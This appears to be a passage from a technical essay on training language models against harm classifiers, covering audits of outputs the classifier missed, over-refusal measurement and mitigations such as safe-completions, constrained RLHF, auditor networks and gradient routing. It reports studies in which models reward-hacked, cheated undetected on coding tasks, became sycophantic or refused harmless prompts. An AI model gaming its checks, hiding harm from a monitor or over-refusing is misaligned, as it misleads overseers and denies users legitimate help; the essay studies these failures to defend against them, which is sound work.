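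The rest could be exploitation, or training may have moved many answers to just below the guard's cut-off. The hybrid reward encourages the second, because it penalises refusals of harmful requests and gives no credit for answers that are safer than the cut-off requires. The team doesn't say whether the hybrid reward penalised answers that the guard labelled controversial. If it didn't, the reward allowed borderline answers by design.

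Three further tests would help separate the two explanations:

- Match the cut-offs. Get graded scores from both evaluators and set the cut-offs so that each flags the same share of the starting model's answers. If they still diverge on the trained model, strictness alone can't be the reason.
- Read the disagreements. At least 232 of the trained model's answers to the 2,000 harmful prompts must have failed the judge and passed WildGuard. Reviewers could read the ones that the training guard also passed, mixed with similar cases from the starting model and without knowing which model wrote them. Mostly borderline answers would point to strictness. Answers that clearly violate the guard's own policy, in forms that were rare before training, would point to exploitation.
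- Rewrite the answers. If the same content in plainer words makes the guard change its verdict, and this happens much more often with the trained model's answers, the policy has learned wording that gets past the guard.

Automated scores and expert judgments can also differ. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, compliance with OpenAI's rules on psychosis-related prompts rose from 27% to 92%, so violations fell by about 89%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o when experts reviewed 677 responses to difficult mental health conversations. The prompts and the baseline may differ between the two comparisons, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated score and the experts disagree, but a developer who had only the automated score would have seen a much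 larger improvement.

### Reading what the classifier passed

Human reviewers have to read unflagged outputs, because a policy that exploits the classifier writes harmful outputs that the classifier misses. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 outputs and the training classifier flags 50, a measured harm rate of 0.5%. Reviewers read all 50 and find 45 harmful. They also read a random sample of 500 of the 9,950 unflagged outputs and find 10 harmful.

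Ten harmful outputs in the sample of 500 is 2%, which implies about 199 among the 9,950 unflagged outputs. Adding the 45 that the classifier correctly flagged gives 244, so the estimated true harm rate is about 2.4%, nearly five times the measured rate. The exact 95% interval for 10 out of 500 is about 1.0% to 3.6%, which puts the true rate between 1.4% and 4.1%. Even the low end is almost three times the measured rate. Ninety per cent of the classifier's flags were correct, but it caught only about 18% of the harmful outputs (between 11% and 32%, allowing for sampling error).

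This last figure is easy to misreport. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a classifier to find posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners, and had annotators check both flagged and unflagged posts. They confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts and found 6 disclosures in 361 unflagged ones. The paper calls 6/361, or 1.7%, the false-negative rate and concludes that missed disclosures are rare. But 1.7% is the share of unflagged posts that contain a disclosure, while the false-negative rate is the share of disclosures that the classifier missed. In the example above, the first share is 2% and the second is 82%.

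*Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that an automatic judge for transaction agents caught roughly a fifth of known defect patterns. With sensitivity that low, the measured rate is close to useless by itself. If such a judge flags 10% of cases and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is about 50%. If it flags nothing, as happened in one of the paper's tests, only human labels can put a bound on the true rate. A developer who corrects a measured rate for classifier errors should also include the uncertainty in those error rates in the corrected result. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, does this by repeatedly resampling both the model outputs and the human-labelled examples.

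A second classifier can make the estimate more precise for the same amount of reading. Suppose it flags 300 of the 9,950 outputs that the training classifier passed, half of those 300 are harmful, and the other 9,650 contain about 49 harmful outputs. If reviewers read 100 of the 300 and 400 of the 9,650, and weight each group by its size, the interval is about 40% narrower than if they read 500 chosen at random from all 9,950. Reviewers still have to read some outputs that both classifiers passed, since both may miss the same kinds of harm.

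Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly mark 1% of harmless outputs as harmful, about five of the ten outputs marked harmful in the unflagged sample could be false alarms. A second reviewer should check every output marked harmful and a sample of the rest.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of this kind on 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the team work for the company that makes Ash. A language-model judge searched for conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed those that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They found three self-harm conversations in which Ash had given no crisis resources. Two clinicians agreed in 97% of the cases they compared, and a third decided the rest.

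Clinicians also reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's labels. Six involved suicide or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had provided crisis resources in each. Stamatis and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that such failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. That's correct, but among conversations that call for crisis resources, zero failures in six is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. The random sample also had less than a one-in-ten chance of including any of the three known failures. Targeted searches are better at finding rare failures, though estimating their rate still takes a random sample.

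### Refusals of harmless prompts

Developers should measure refusals separately on harmful and harmless prompts, because a combined rate can rise either when the model refuses more harmful requests or when it refuses more harmless ones. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that JailbreakBench, a standard test set, separates the two kinds of prompt.

The set of harmless prompts has to be large enough to detect a small rise in refusals. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) measures over-refusal on only the 250 benign prompts in XSTest, where a rise from 5% to 8% is seven or eight prompts. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) adds four more sets, the largest of which, OR-Bench-Hard, has 1,319 prompts. At a refusal rate of 5%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 250 prompts and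 0.6 with 1,319. It also helps to run the starting model on the same prompts, because reviewers can then examine the prompts that the starting model answered but the trained policy refuses.

Many of these prompts are chosen to look alarming, so developers also need a sample of ordinary requests to see whether the model now refuses those too.

Refusal detectors also make mistakes. The Qwen3Guard model used in the training experiment caught 98.4% of refusals on WildGuardTest, but about one in six of the responses it labelled refusals were not refusals. It also isn't built to catch answers that don't refuse but leave out everything useful. Reviewers need to judge whether those answers do what the user asked.

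### Prompts of a new kind

The Qwen Team tested the policy on prompts it had not seen before, taken from the same collection as the training prompts. This is a fair test of whether the policy memorised its training set, but a weaker test of how it responds when people ask for harmful things in other ways.

Real users can be hard to anticipate. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier didn't trigger.

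New prompts also need to be difficult enough to show an improvement. Stamatis and colleagues found that Ash and six general-purpose models all responded appropriately to nearly every prompt they used from SimpleSafetyTests, which left little room for improvement. On another set, about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, harm rates ranged from 6.2% to 52.0%.

The starting model should also answer the new prompts. Suppose people judge that training reduced harmful answers from 20% to 1% on familiar prompts but only from 20% to 15% on new ones. Harm has fallen, but most of the improvement is specific to the familiar prompts. This failure to generalise can happen even with a perfect classifier.

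### Repeating the audit across checkpoints

A single audit measures how much harm the classifier misses but not whether training caused it. In the worked example, the classifier missed harm in about 2% of all outputs. If it also missed harm in 2% of the starting model's outputs, training has removed only harm that the classifier catches. If it missed harm in 0.2% of the starting model's outputs, training has moved the policy towards harm that the classifier misses.

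Developers should track missed harm as a share of all outputs rather than the classifier's sensitivity, which falls in both cases. If reviewers check 500 unflagged outputs per checkpoint, a rise from one harmful output to ten is clear evidence of a real increase, but a rise from five to ten could easily be chance. To keep the comparison fair, the prompts and the definition of harm should stay the same, and reviewers should see outputs from different checkpoints in mixed order.

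Human audits are too slow to run at every checkpoint, so developers also need signals they can watch in between. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation failures, warn that a symptom alone doesn't identify which kind of failure produced it. Each of these signs has an innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | Possible exploitation | Possible innocent cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
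| The training classifier's harm rate falls much faster than an independent one's | The policy has found answers that only the training classifier misses | The independent classifier is stricter or covers more kinds of harm | Read outputs on which they disagree |
| Style or length changes suddenly | The new style lowers the harm score without changing the content | The reward model prefers it, or safe answers need more explanation | Compare scores with and without the new style |
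| Refusals rise | The policy avoids flags by declining everything that looks risky | It declines more harmful requests, or the batch contains more of them | Count refusals of harmless prompts |
| The multiplier is near zero but audits find harm | Missed harm has replaced flagged harm | The classifier always understated harm, or the audit uses harder prompts | Compare missed harm with the starting model's |

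A multiplier near zero had an innocent cause in Han's experiment with deflated scores, which understated harm from the start.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* investigates why the word "goblin" had become more common with successive models. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. A reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. An auditor of a harm classifier could compare harm scores in the same way when a phrase such as a stock disclaimer starts to spread. If the phrase lowers the score and reviewers see no difference in harm, the classifier has a weakness that training can exploit.

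KL divergence from the starting model is a poor warning sign, because a policy can learn a simple trick, such as the flattering tone that Wang and colleagues mention, without raising the divergence much.

### Signs inside the reward model

Some researchers look for exploitation in a reward model's internal representation of a response, the list of numbers it computes before the final score. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models with an information bottleneck, which pushes the representation to discard whatever doesn't help predict human preferences. When a policy began to exploit the reward, many of its responses became outliers in that representation.

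Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned this into a statistical test. They first compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the representations of the starting model's responses. A new response with representation s then has the squared distance

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

which measures how far it lies from the mean relative to the usual spread in each direction. If the starting representations are roughly normal, D² follows a known distribution, the chi-squared. The test labels a response an outlier if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time. With two uncorrelated dimensions, a response three standard deviations out in one and one in the other has D² = 9 + 1 = 10. The chance of a value at least that large is 0.7%, so it counts as an outlier.

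The warning signal is the share of outliers among the policy's responses. Across four language models trained with a standard reward model, this share stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. Responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward lay much further out than normal ones, and exploitation was worse on harmlessness prompts than on helpfulness prompts. The method depends on the bottleneck, because outliers in an ordinary reward model didn't reliably indicate exploitation.

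The results don't apply directly to a harm limit. Miao and colleagues studied reward models, not a classifier that enforces a constraint. They also counted excessive caution as exploitation, along with off-target and repetitive answers, so some responses the test flags on harmlessness prompts may be over-refusals rather than missed harm. The test also relies on responses being far from the starting model's. If the starting model already gave a kind of harmful answer 2% of the time, the test may miss those answers when the policy gives them more often.

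Other detectors learn from examples of exploitation. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one on a reward model's activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains one on the policy's activations as it writes, to distinguish a version of the model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking from a control version. Such detectors may miss exploits that don't resemble their examples.

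For now, developers can use these detectors to choose outputs for human review. A false alarm then takes a reviewer a few minutes to read, and reviewers can also check a random sample of the remaining outputs to catch what the detectors miss.

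## Making the harm classifier harder to exploit

When an audit finds harmful answers that the classifier passed, developers can change the reward, train less, improve the classifier, or change what training does with a flagged answer. They would probably start with the reward, because changing it doesn't require a new classifier.

### Rewarding safe answers that still help

In the worked example of missed harm, true harm fell from 40% to 14% when a tenth of the starting responses were safe answers that earned as much reward as the harmful ones. The Qwen3Guard hybrid reward penalised refusals, whereas OpenAI's safe-completion training lets a good refusal earn a high reward.

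Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. One model scores how well a response follows written safety rules, and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two. A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining why it can't and offering safe alternatives. With invented scores for a question that has both legitimate and dangerous uses:

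| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Borderline answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Dangerous answer, detected | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dangerous answer, missed | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A dangerous answer that the classifier misses still gets the highest reward, but that reward is 0.4 higher than for the best safe response, a refusal with alternatives, and 0.9 higher than for a bare refusal. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the missed answer by about 55 relative to the refusal with alternatives, and by about 8,100 relative to the bare refusal.

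Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. External reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety rules. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal model, and found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It also gave a third fewer answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. The reviewers had no part in the training reward, so their ratings are better evidence than a higher safety score would be, though they may have missed technical harm that only a specialist would recognise.

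The method needs written rules for each category of harm and two scoring models that can apply them. It also has no harm limit. In the table, the borderline answer scores higher than the safest useful one because a little extra helpfulness outweighs a small violation. OpenAI's automatic graders found a small drop in safety on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the extra failures were probably mild. A developer who needs a stated harm rate could use the helpfulness score alone as the reward, since it already gives credit for safe alternatives, and keep the multiplier for harm.

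### Stopping before the scores mislead

The KL penalty is usually already in place, so trying a heavier one takes almost no work. Beigi and colleagues measured its effect on sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without the penalty raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the penalty, the rate rose to 53.8%, an increase about 40% smaller. But the penalty also lowered helpfulness by 9.1 points, about a quarter of the gain from training.

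Early stopping has a similar effect but needs a reliable signal for when to stop. Developers can collect fresh human ratings throughout training and stop when those ratings fall. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that when training uses several scores, each stops tracking quality at a different point, so no single stopping time suits them all.

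They call the score above which quality starts to fall a proxy point. To find these points, they trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two scores. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. They measured quality with separate text metrics instead of human judgment. When they trained on either score alone, quality rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores, and it peaked at different values from the two proxy points found separately, so proxy points for correlated scores need to be measured jointly.

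Their constrained training holds each score at its proxy point θ_j while staying as close as possible to the starting model:

minimise KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[r_j] = θ_j for every score j.

Each constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier. With an equality constraint, the multiplier can also become negative, and training then pushes the score back down. Moskovitz and colleagues report better evaluation scores as a result. They also tried inequality constraints, which stop pushing a score up once it reaches its target but don't prevent it from rising further.

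For a harm classifier, the inequality is the right choice. Suppose human audits at four checkpoints, with invented figures, give:

| Measured harm rate | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate by human review | 10% | 6% | 5% | 6% |

The proxy point is around 2%, so the developer should set the harm limit there. An ordinary multiplier then falls towards zero once the policy is below 2%, which limits how much the developer relies on the classifier. With an equality constraint, the multiplier would become negative if measured harm fell to 1%, and training would reward flagged answers.

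A ceiling on the helpfulness score can also reduce exploitation. In the worked example at λ = 10, a multiplier of 2/3 on this ceiling would cut the effective reward for harmful answers from 3 to 1, and true harm from 40% to 8%. But it would also weaken the reward for good answers to ordinary questions.

Finding the proxy point requires many human labels. Distinguishing a 5% harm rate from 6% at two standard errors takes about 4,200 labelled outputs per checkpoint. There may also be no turning point. In the worked example, true harm levelled off at 40%. A proxy point therefore marks where further pressure stops helping, and the policy at that point can still be very harmful.

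Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, criticise the KL penalty and constrained RLHF for limiting how far the model moves without regard to where the reward model is reliable. They tested whether every token in a response was one that a model of the reward model's training data would produce. The reward model agreed with a gold model's preferences 75.91% of the time on responses that passed this test and 58.10% of the time on the rest, which is not much better than guessing. The responses that failed became more common as training went on.

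Their remedy gives the lowest possible value to any token outside the training data and doesn't change the others. This should help when a classifier fails on unfamiliar text. It wouldn't help in the worked example, where the starting policy already writes the harmful answers that the classifier misses, and similar answers may well be in the training data with the wrong label. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes gradient regularization as another alternative to the KL penalty. This method steers training towards regions where the reward is more accurate. The paper links that accuracy to flat optima, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely alter the reward.

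### Using several classifiers

An ensemble combines the scores of several models so that an answer has to get past all of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied this with reward models, using a gold model to judge the results, as Gao and colleagues did. The ensemble can average the scores, adjust them for disagreement, or use the most pessimistic one, which for harm is the highest.

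The benefit depends on whether the classifiers miss different answers. Take two classifiers that each miss 5% of the starting policy's harmful answers in the worked example, and train on the higher of their scores with λ = 10:

| Share of each classifier's misses that the other also misses | True harm after training |
|---|---|
| All | 40% |
| Half | 25% |
| 5% (independent) | 3% |

Classifiers trained on the same labels from the same base model will probably be near the top of the table. In the sycophancy test by Beigi and colleagues, averaging several reward models cut the sycophancy rate to 49.8%, slightly better than the KL penalty, but with lower helpfulness. They suggest that reward models trained on the same data share its biases, so comparing the models can't reveal those biases.

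Every extra classifier also has to score every response. If two classifiers each flag 3% of harmless answers, and their errors are independent, taking the higher score flags 5.9% of them. Developers who add a classifier therefore have to measure the false-alarm floor again before keeping the old limit.

### Retraining on the policy's own answers

Human labels can correct an error that every available classifier makes, but the labeled answers need to come from a policy that often triggers that error. In the worked example, a random sample of 500 answers would contain about 10 harmful answers that the classifier missed if it came from the starting policy, and 200 if it came from the trained policy. The trained policy is therefore a far better source of examples for retraining, even though nobody would want to release it.

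Safe RLHF had three rounds, with red-teaming in the second and third. The cost model's accuracy at separating harmful from harmless responses was 95.6% in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third.

The test data changed along with the classifier, so these figures don't show that the classifier got worse. Once a policy stops giving obviously harmful answers, the remaining cases are harder to classify, and red-teaming adds more hard cases. Developers can separate the two effects by testing every version of the classifier on every round's data. If the third version scores higher than the first on third-round data, retraining has helped with current answers. If it scores lower on first-round data, it has become worse at classifying older examples, and the next round should include more of them.

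Each round requires new labels and usually another training run, since Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by restarting from the original model. The new classifier will also miss some harmful outputs, which the next policy may learn to produce. Developers have to reset the numerical limit for each new classifier.

### Searching for weaknesses before training

Adversarial Reward Auditing, the method of Beigi and colleagues, looks for a reward model's weaknesses before the real run. It trains a separate copy of the policy to find responses that the reward model overrates. An auditor network learns at the same time to tell those responses from good ones, using the reward model's internal activations. In the real run, the auditor stays fixed and the reward becomes

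R · A^γ,

where R is the original reward, A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that a response is good, and γ sets how severe the correction is. On a test set in which good and exploiting responses had almost the same reward, the average A was 0.89 for good responses and 0.21 for exploiting ones. With γ = 2, responses with those values of A keep 79% and 4% of their reward.

They compared the method with other defences on programming tasks that allowed the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to cheat:

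| Training | Answers that cheat | Tasks solved on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No defence | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the exploits found | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the exploits worked better than using an ensemble, and using the auditor worked best. Even with the auditor, the model cheated almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

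The method would need changes to work with a harm limit. A harmful answer that the classifier misses has a harm score near zero, and multiplying that score by A leaves it near zero. One option is to train on 1 − (1 − c)·A, where c is the classifier's probability of harm. A missed harmful answer with c = 0.05 and A = 0.2 would then score 0.81. A safe answer with c = 0.05 and A = 0.9 would rise to 0.145, so the limit would need recalibrating. The original formula also has a problem with negative rewards, because a small A moves them closer to zero and so raises the reward for an exploiting response.

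Nobody has shown that an auditor trained on other kinds of exploitation would detect harm that the classifier misses. Auditors transferred fairly well between sycophancy and a bias towards long answers, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of those and cheating on code. Developers would therefore have to train an auditor on exploits of the harm classifier itself, which takes an extra reinforcement-learning run and access to the classifier's activations.

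### A limit on the exploiting part of the reward

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate what training rewarded in a model that has already learned to exploit its reward. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and four from the model it was trained from, and train a network to pick out the trained model's response. In the closed-form solution, the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response depends only on the reward and the prompt, so a network that does this well has recovered the reward up to a scale factor and a constant that can differ between prompts.

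A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features that are mostly inactive, then splits the estimated reward into a sum of contributions. The method marks a feature as exploiting if it adds to the reward on known examples of exploitation, and does so by more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. Training can then continue under a familiar kind of constraint:

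maximise E[R_clean] subject to E[R_exploit] ≤ ε.

R_exploit is the sum of the marked features' contributions, R_clean is the rest, and ε is typically 10% to 20% of the original exploiting contribution. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint.

The safety experiment dealt with excessive caution. The marked features corresponded to stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. These are the results:

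| Method | Refusals of benign prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Limit with a multiplier | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Fixed penalty on the marked features | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The model refused far fewer benign prompts without answering more harmful ones. The multiplier did about as well as the fixed penalty, so its advantage is that nobody has to tune the penalty's weight.

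This makes *IR³* a promising remedy for over-refusal, though no one has tested it against missed harm. It needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploitation, and an audit could supply these only after reviewers know what to look for. It also works only after a full training run. R_exploit is also a learned estimate, so a policy could satisfy the new limit by exploiting features that nobody has marked.

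### Confining what the policy learns from flagged answers

The methods above all include a detector's output in the reward, which creates an incentive for behaviour the detector misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, which keeps the detector's output out of the reward and uses it only to decide which parameters to update.

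1. Developers freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, called retain and forget. Both are active while the model writes its answers.
2. An unflagged answer updates both sets. A flagged answer keeps its full reward but updates only the forget set, with double weight.
3. In parallel, the model trains with only the retain set active, usually on tasks where cheating isn't possible. This keeps the final model competent.
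4. After training, developers delete the forget set.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles through code that allowed three ways of cheating, only one of which the detector could recognise. Penalising detected cheating eliminated that kind, but the model learned to cheat undetected on about 26% of its attempts. A developer who relied on the detector would have concluded that the model was honest, since it detected no cheating. With GRAFT, the model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38% of attempts during training. Once the team deleted the forget set, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When both sets learned from every answer, deleting the forget set still left cheating at about 22%, so it matters which set learns from which answers.

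The worked example suggests why this can work. Without a penalty, harmful answers that the classifier flagged grew to 88% of all answers, while those it missed grew to only 5%, because flagged answers got just as much reward and were already more common. With a heavy penalty, missed harm reached 40%. GRAFT trains the policy without a penalty, then relies on the deletion to remove both kinds of harm. This fails if what the forget set learns from flagged answers doesn't carry over to missed ones.

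The team also ran GRAFT on a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments, and the model cheated less than it did with any other method they tested. Without step 3, however, its performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the environments.

A larger test used supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained cheating. The team labelled a random fifth of the cheating sessions. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for the untrained model and for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Zero in 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and each method had only one run. Without that prompt, nearly all the methods had low cheating rates, and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

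Ward and colleagues chose settings in which a penalty was known to fail, so the results don't show how often it fails in practice. Their reinforcement-learning runs used simple detectors with a definite blind spot, single-turn tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters. None used a language model as the detector or dealt with harmful text. GRAFT can also delete useful skills that end up in the forget set. If the model cheats on every attempt during training, it never learns the intended behaviour.

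Deleting the forget set removes only what training added, so a starting model that already answers many harmful requests may keep doing so. GRAFT also doesn't limit the harm rate while it runs, and the policy may write more harmful text than before, so it isn't suitable when real users see the answers during training. The team recommends that a developer with two classifiers consider using one for the usual penalty and the other for routing. The limit would then apply to the first classifier's score, and someone would have to check the harm rate again after the deletion.

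### Keeping one measure out of training

In the arithmetic experiment, the team found undetected cheating because they had a separate test that was never used in training. A developer working with harmful text can do something similar by reserving one classifier and a set of human labels for audits.

Reserving a classifier makes the policy worse in some cases. In the ensemble example where the two classifiers share half their misses, training on both brings true harm down to 25%, while training on one leaves it at 40%. But the reserved classifier then flags about 20% of the answers while the training classifier flags almost none, and that gap is a clear warning. With both in training, they together flag about 0.04% of the answers, and only human reviewers could find the 25% that are harmful. The warning is worth more than the 15 percentage points of harm reduction, because nobody should release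 either policy.

That argument is weaker when the second classifier catches nearly everything the first one misses. If their misses are independent, training on both cuts true harm to 3%, which is a large benefit to give up. The developer could then train on both and use human labels or a third classifier for the audit. Any classifier reserved for the audit should have a different base model and different training data from the first, since one that misses the same harmful outputs would not detect the exploitation.

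Reserving a third of the human-labelled comparisons shortens the useful distance from the starting policy by only 0.4 nats, according to Aouad and colleagues' formula for reward models. But if a rare category of harm has only 60 labelled examples, reserving 20 may leave too few to train the classifier.

A measure can also influence training indirectly. If a developer tries twenty penalty weights and keeps the run with the best score from the reserved classifier, that choice favours runs that happen to exploit the classifier. Similarly, the single-run version of constrained RLHF uses its trusted measure during training to decide the level at which to hold each score, so that measure can no longer serve as an independent check on the result.

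Audits will also give developers their most informative labels for training the next classifier. Developers can add these examples to the training data, provided that they judge the next policy on newly labelled answers. Reusing the old answers would mostly test whether the classifier had learned to avoid mistakes that reviewers already knew about.
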